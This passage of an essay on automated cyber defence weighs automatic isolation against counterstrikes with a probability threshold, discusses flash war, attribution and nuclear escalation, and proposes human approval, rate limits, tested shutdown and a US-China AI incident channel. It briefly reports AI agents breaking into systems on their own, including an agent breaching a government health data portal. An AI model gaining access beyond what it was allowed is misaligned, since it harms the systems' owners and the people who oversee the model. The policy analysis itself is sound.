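- They should try discarding the malicious traffic before anything else, then stopping only the malicious program on the attacking computer. Shutting down the whole computer is a last resort.
- They could tell the computer's administrator and the national police what they are doing and why.

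The exception is hard to apply because someone has to judge within minutes, when there is the least evidence, that there is "no other way", and the attacking computer may also be running part of a hospital. Feaver and Geers warn that disrupting public health services could lead to war crimes charges. They also expected a counterattack to need so much technical work that people would be involved anyway. That was a reasonable assumption in 2017, but AI agents that can break into systems by themselves have weakened it.

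### A decision rule

A simple calculation shows why isolation and counterstrikes need different standards. Suppose an alert is real with probability *p*. If it is real, acting at once averts harm *B*, which the attacker would have done while the defender waited for approval. If it is false, acting causes harm *C*. On average, acting averts *pB* and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

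*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 50, in arbitrary units, some invented values of *C* give these thresholds:

| Action | Harm if the alarm is false (*C*) | Act automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 2% |
| Disable an account | 5 | 9% |
| Shut down a service | 200 | 80% |
| Counterstrike | 1,000 | 95% |

In the earlier example of a network with a million events a day, only 1% of alerts were real when the detector wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000. That is too low to justify even isolating a laptop. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000, 9% of alerts would be real, which is easily enough to justify it.

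*B* is only the part of the attack's harm done during the wait. If a spy has been in the network for four months, another ten minutes may add only 0.1 to the harm. The threshold for isolating the laptop without asking anyone is then 91%. Likewise, the benefit of a counterstrike is only the harm that isolation would not prevent. If isolation averts 45 of the 50, a counterstrike averts the other 5, and its threshold rises to 99.5%.

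For a counterstrike, *p* must also account for the chance of choosing the wrong target. A defender who is 99% sure that an attack is real, and 90% sure who is behind it, has an 89% chance of striking the right party, which is below even the 95% in the table.

### Where the rule fails

The rule becomes unreliable when an attacker can fake the evidence. Suppose a pattern of traffic has meant a real attack by a particular country in 98 cases out of 100, so the software strikes back whenever it detects that pattern. Other attackers learn this and fake the pattern 20 times. Now only 98 of 120 cases, or 82%, are real attacks by that country, but the software will keep striking until someone updates its figures.

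People also have more reason to fake evidence when the response is more harmful. Tricking a company into isolating one laptop is hardly worth the effort, but an automatic counterstrike would let a small group use fake evidence to aim a government's cyber weapons at a country of the group's choice.

The rule also fails if the other side responds automatically. Suppose any counterstrike, justified or not, triggers retaliation that does the defender 60 units of harm. Even a correctly aimed counterstrike then prevents 50 units of harm but causes 60, so no level of certainty would justify it.

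Finally, the harms may not add up linearly. If isolating one laptop does 1 unit of harm, isolating all 5,000 of a company's laptops at once could stop its work entirely and do far more than 5,000 units of harm. A faulty update can cause this, as McAfee's customers found in 2010.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he warned of a "flash war", the most extreme case of automatic responses setting each other off, by analogy with flash crashes in share prices.

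Scharre argues that if one military's software makes decisions faster, even poor ones, its rivals may feel they have to automate too. Each military can test its own systems, but not how they will interact with an enemy's. In a conflict, the two sides' software could escalate before commanders understood what was happening. Markets have circuit breakers to halt trading, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. He also values people's ability to follow vague orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war.

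Scharre expects large-scale fighting at this speed to be several decades away. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the comparison to automated retaliation with missiles. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments write their red lines into drone software, and each automatic response crosses another red line until almost everyone is dead. Both examples illustrate how a flash war might happen, but they are not evidence that one is likely.

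In an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a treaty that would require every military AI system to include a circuit breaker. If the number of combatants, fronts or types of weapon grew too quickly, the systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that an aggressor could stay just below the threshold and still achieve its aims.

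A larger problem is that each side would have to trust the other's software to stop. A trader cannot ignore a halt, but an army could, and it would gain most by doing so just after its enemy had paused. The article cites as a precedent the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors can count chemical stocks, but a government could change its software soon after they left.

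A flash war in cyberspace also requires a supply of prepared attacks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes cyber operations as "tactically fast, operationally slow" because attackers need detailed intelligence and custom engineering for almost every new target. On this view, two automated cyber forces would soon use up their prepared attacks.

AI agents may shorten the preparation for a cyberattack. But even the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted for days, which is long enough for people to confer by telephone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) claims that interacting automated systems may leave defenders less time to understand an incident before it spreads. There is much better evidence for this more modest claim than for a war that starts and escalates within seconds.

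### Deterrence without a known attacker

Supporters of counterstrikes hope that the threat of retaliation will discourage attacks. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled that threat mathematically, with one defender and several possible attackers. The defender gains something by retaliating against the guilty party but loses something if she hits an innocent one. She can make three mistakes: believing in an attack that did not happen, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker.

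All three mistakes have happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but it was a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. NORAD had also mistaken a test for an attack in 1979. Stuxnet, a malicious program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges for over a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, break-ins to military networks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators blamed Iraq. A strike team went to Abu Dhabi before the culprits were found to be teenagers, some of them in California.

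The main finding is that attackers can hide behind one another. Suppose country A attacks three times a year and country B once, and the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. When it points to B, the chance that B is guilty is 57%. If A starts attacking nine times a year, that chance falls to 31%. A defender who retaliates only when she is more than 50% sure will then stop retaliating against B, so B may attack more often. Baliga and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to plan deterrence one enemy at a time.

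They also find that better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates when she is at least 70% sure who attacked her, and in each of 100 attacks the evidence makes one suspect 80% likely to be guilty. She retaliates every time and hits the guilty party in 80 cases. A new forensic test then splits the attacks into 50 in which the suspect is 98% likely to be guilty and 50 in which he is 62% likely. She now retaliates only in the first 50 and hits the guilty party in 49. Her mistakes fall from 20 to 1, but the number of attacks for which the guilty party goes unpunished rises from 20 to 51.

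In the model, the defender does better if she can commit to her response in advance. The best commitment is selective, and may mean retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same researchers recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not. Automatic counterstrikes seem to offer commitment, because software would carry out the threat even if leaders had second thoughts. But a counterstrike within seconds would usually have to rely on ambiguous evidence.

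A commitment to retaliate can also be carried out slowly. A government could promise to punish attackers and then take months to identify them. Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, according to Feaver and Geers.

The model applies only to attackers who weigh the risk of punishment, unlike OpenAI in July 2026.

### Mistaking spying for preparation for nuclear war

A cyber operation could also cause a nuclear false alarm. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how a government might wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces or the networks that control them.

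A government might find spying software and mistake it for a weapon. The two can look alike, and working out what a program does may take longer than a crisis allows. A program meant for ordinary military computers might also spread by accident into nuclear systems, especially because some American satellites and communication links serve both. A third country might also have planted the software, but a government in a confrontation would probably suspect its opponent, as American officials did in 1998.

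If a government fears it is about to lose its ability to retaliate, it may move its missiles out of their bases, issue nuclear threats or, in the extreme case, use a nuclear weapon. In 2018 the United States publicly kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command systems.

Waiting is a less reliable way to expose a false alarm about a cyberattack than a false report of missiles, which is disproved when nothing explodes. A well-hidden cyberattack might show no sign until someone tried to launch a missile and failed, so the absence of damage proves little. Acton also points out that operators might blame an enemy for an ordinary breakdown, particularly if their superiors would otherwise blame them.

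Lindsay stresses that nuclear command networks are hard to penetrate. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was less sensitive. This makes Acton's scenarios less likely, but the states most able to attempt such an intrusion are other nuclear powers. An attempt would therefore probably involve the countries whose mistakes would matter most. Acton cites no case in which cyber interference led to a nuclear alert. His argument depends on what frightened leaders might believe, and the Soviet fears of 1983 make it plausible.

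Acton suggests that governments agree not to carry out cyber operations against one another's nuclear systems. Lindsay thinks cyber arms control is hardly credible, because it requires states that rely on deception to promise not to deceive. Acton accepts that nobody could verify such an agreement in the usual way, but argues that states might keep to it for fear of discovery and a response in kind. He points to the 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking. American counterintelligence officials later reported that Chinese hacking had decreased, although it had not stopped.

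### Safeguards a defender can adopt alone

Feaver and Geers would in most cases require **human approval for effects outside one's own network**. Acton wants senior civilian officials to approve any operation that might escalate a conflict, and the president to approve any that touches another country's nuclear systems. The precedent is presidential control of nuclear weapons. One objection is that evidence on a foreign server may disappear while officials deliberate, though the delay should usually be tolerable because the defender can keep blocking the attack in the meantime. Another is that officials may simply approve whatever they see, so Acton proposes giving them at least two options with different risks.

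**Independent corroboration.** Lindsay recommends backup sensors that rely on different physical effects, as the satellites and radars of the nuclear warning system do. He acknowledges that this is expensive and gives people more information to process. On a computer network, an intruder may also alter several sources at once, so at least one source should come from outside the network.

**Automatic limits on rate and scope.** A single network could use a simpler version of the battlefield circuit breaker without a treaty. Its software might isolate up to ten computers an hour and then need permission to isolate more. Knight Capital's losses show the value of a limit that stops the system. But a fast attack could spread beyond ten computers, or the attacker could use up the allowance with decoys. The limit should therefore be higher for office laptops than for machines whose isolation would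 do more harm.

One proposed rule is to take reversible actions first. Feaver and Geers's order of responses partly follows this rule, as did the bomber alerts of 1980. The objection is that a mild response may warn an intruder, who then hides or destroys data before the defender acts more strongly. Software may also lock out the administrators needed to undo its action.

**Tested shutdown.** Knight Capital's failure showed the need for a procedure for switching off faulty software. In cyber defence, an attacker could provoke a shutdown to leave the network unprotected. Stopping only the automatic actions and keeping detection running would be safer, much as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes keeping sensors on during a battlefield pause. Staff also need to practise the shutdown, although drills can cause false alarms.

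### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The remaining proposal needs an opponent's cooperation. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments confirm the channel but use different names for the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

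Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan on 10 November at a gala in New York, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reports that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange ideas for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

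The governments also need a threshold for reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

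Triolo adds that both countries would first have to require AI companies to report incidents to their own governments. Even that requirement would not have produced an immediate warning in July 2026, because OpenAI took days to recognise its agents.

Such channels have a discouraging record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. A separate defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and follow up.

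In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. This seems sensible because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer a call. Although a guilty government could still deny everything, an innocent one could share records that exposed a forgery. No safeguard on the victim's own network could provide those records.

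### Does the comparison hold?

| | Nuclear warning | Trading | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | A few serious false alarms in a bad year | Thousands of trading pauses a year | Often hundreds or thousands of alerts a day |
| Stakes of a wrong response | Possibly millions of lives | Money | Usually small, occasionally lives |
| Reversibility | None after a missile launch | Exchanges can cancel some trades | Often good on one's own network, poor elsewhere |
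| Deception | No known part in the major false alarms | Spoofing and false news | Routine |
| Neutral referee | None | Exchanges and regulators | None between states |

Because cyber alerts are frequent, a company can check thousands of past alerts and estimate how often its software is wrong, whereas nobody can measure how well a nuclear warning system would detect a real attack. But past results are a poor guide once attackers adapt to deceive the software.

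The trading comparison works best inside a single organisation, where managers can stop every automatic action at once, much as an exchange can stop every trade. The comparison fails between hostile states, for the reason Scharre gives.

Several researchers think the nuclear comparison fits cyber operations poorly. Lindsay calls it misleading to see them as a new weapon of mass destruction. Most do little damage, victims can often repair it, and attackers rely on secrecy, whereas a nuclear threat deters only if the enemy knows about it. Miller, in *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?*, adds that nuclear technology arrived suddenly, as a weapon under one government's control, while computer networks spread over decades and became part of civilian life. In 2011, Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, told Congress that casually applying ideas such as deterrence to cyberspace was "a recipe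 for failure".

The comparison with nuclear warning is a poor guide to everyday cyber defence. A security team that demanded the certainty required for a nuclear decision before isolating a laptop would let many intruders spread, and one that assumed every attack could be traced to its source might retaliate against the wrong country. The comparison is more useful for a counterstrike abroad, which may be impossible to undo and which no outside authority can stop. If a cyber operation reaches the networks that control nuclear weapons, officers on the other side may actually have to decide whether a nuclear attack is about to begin.
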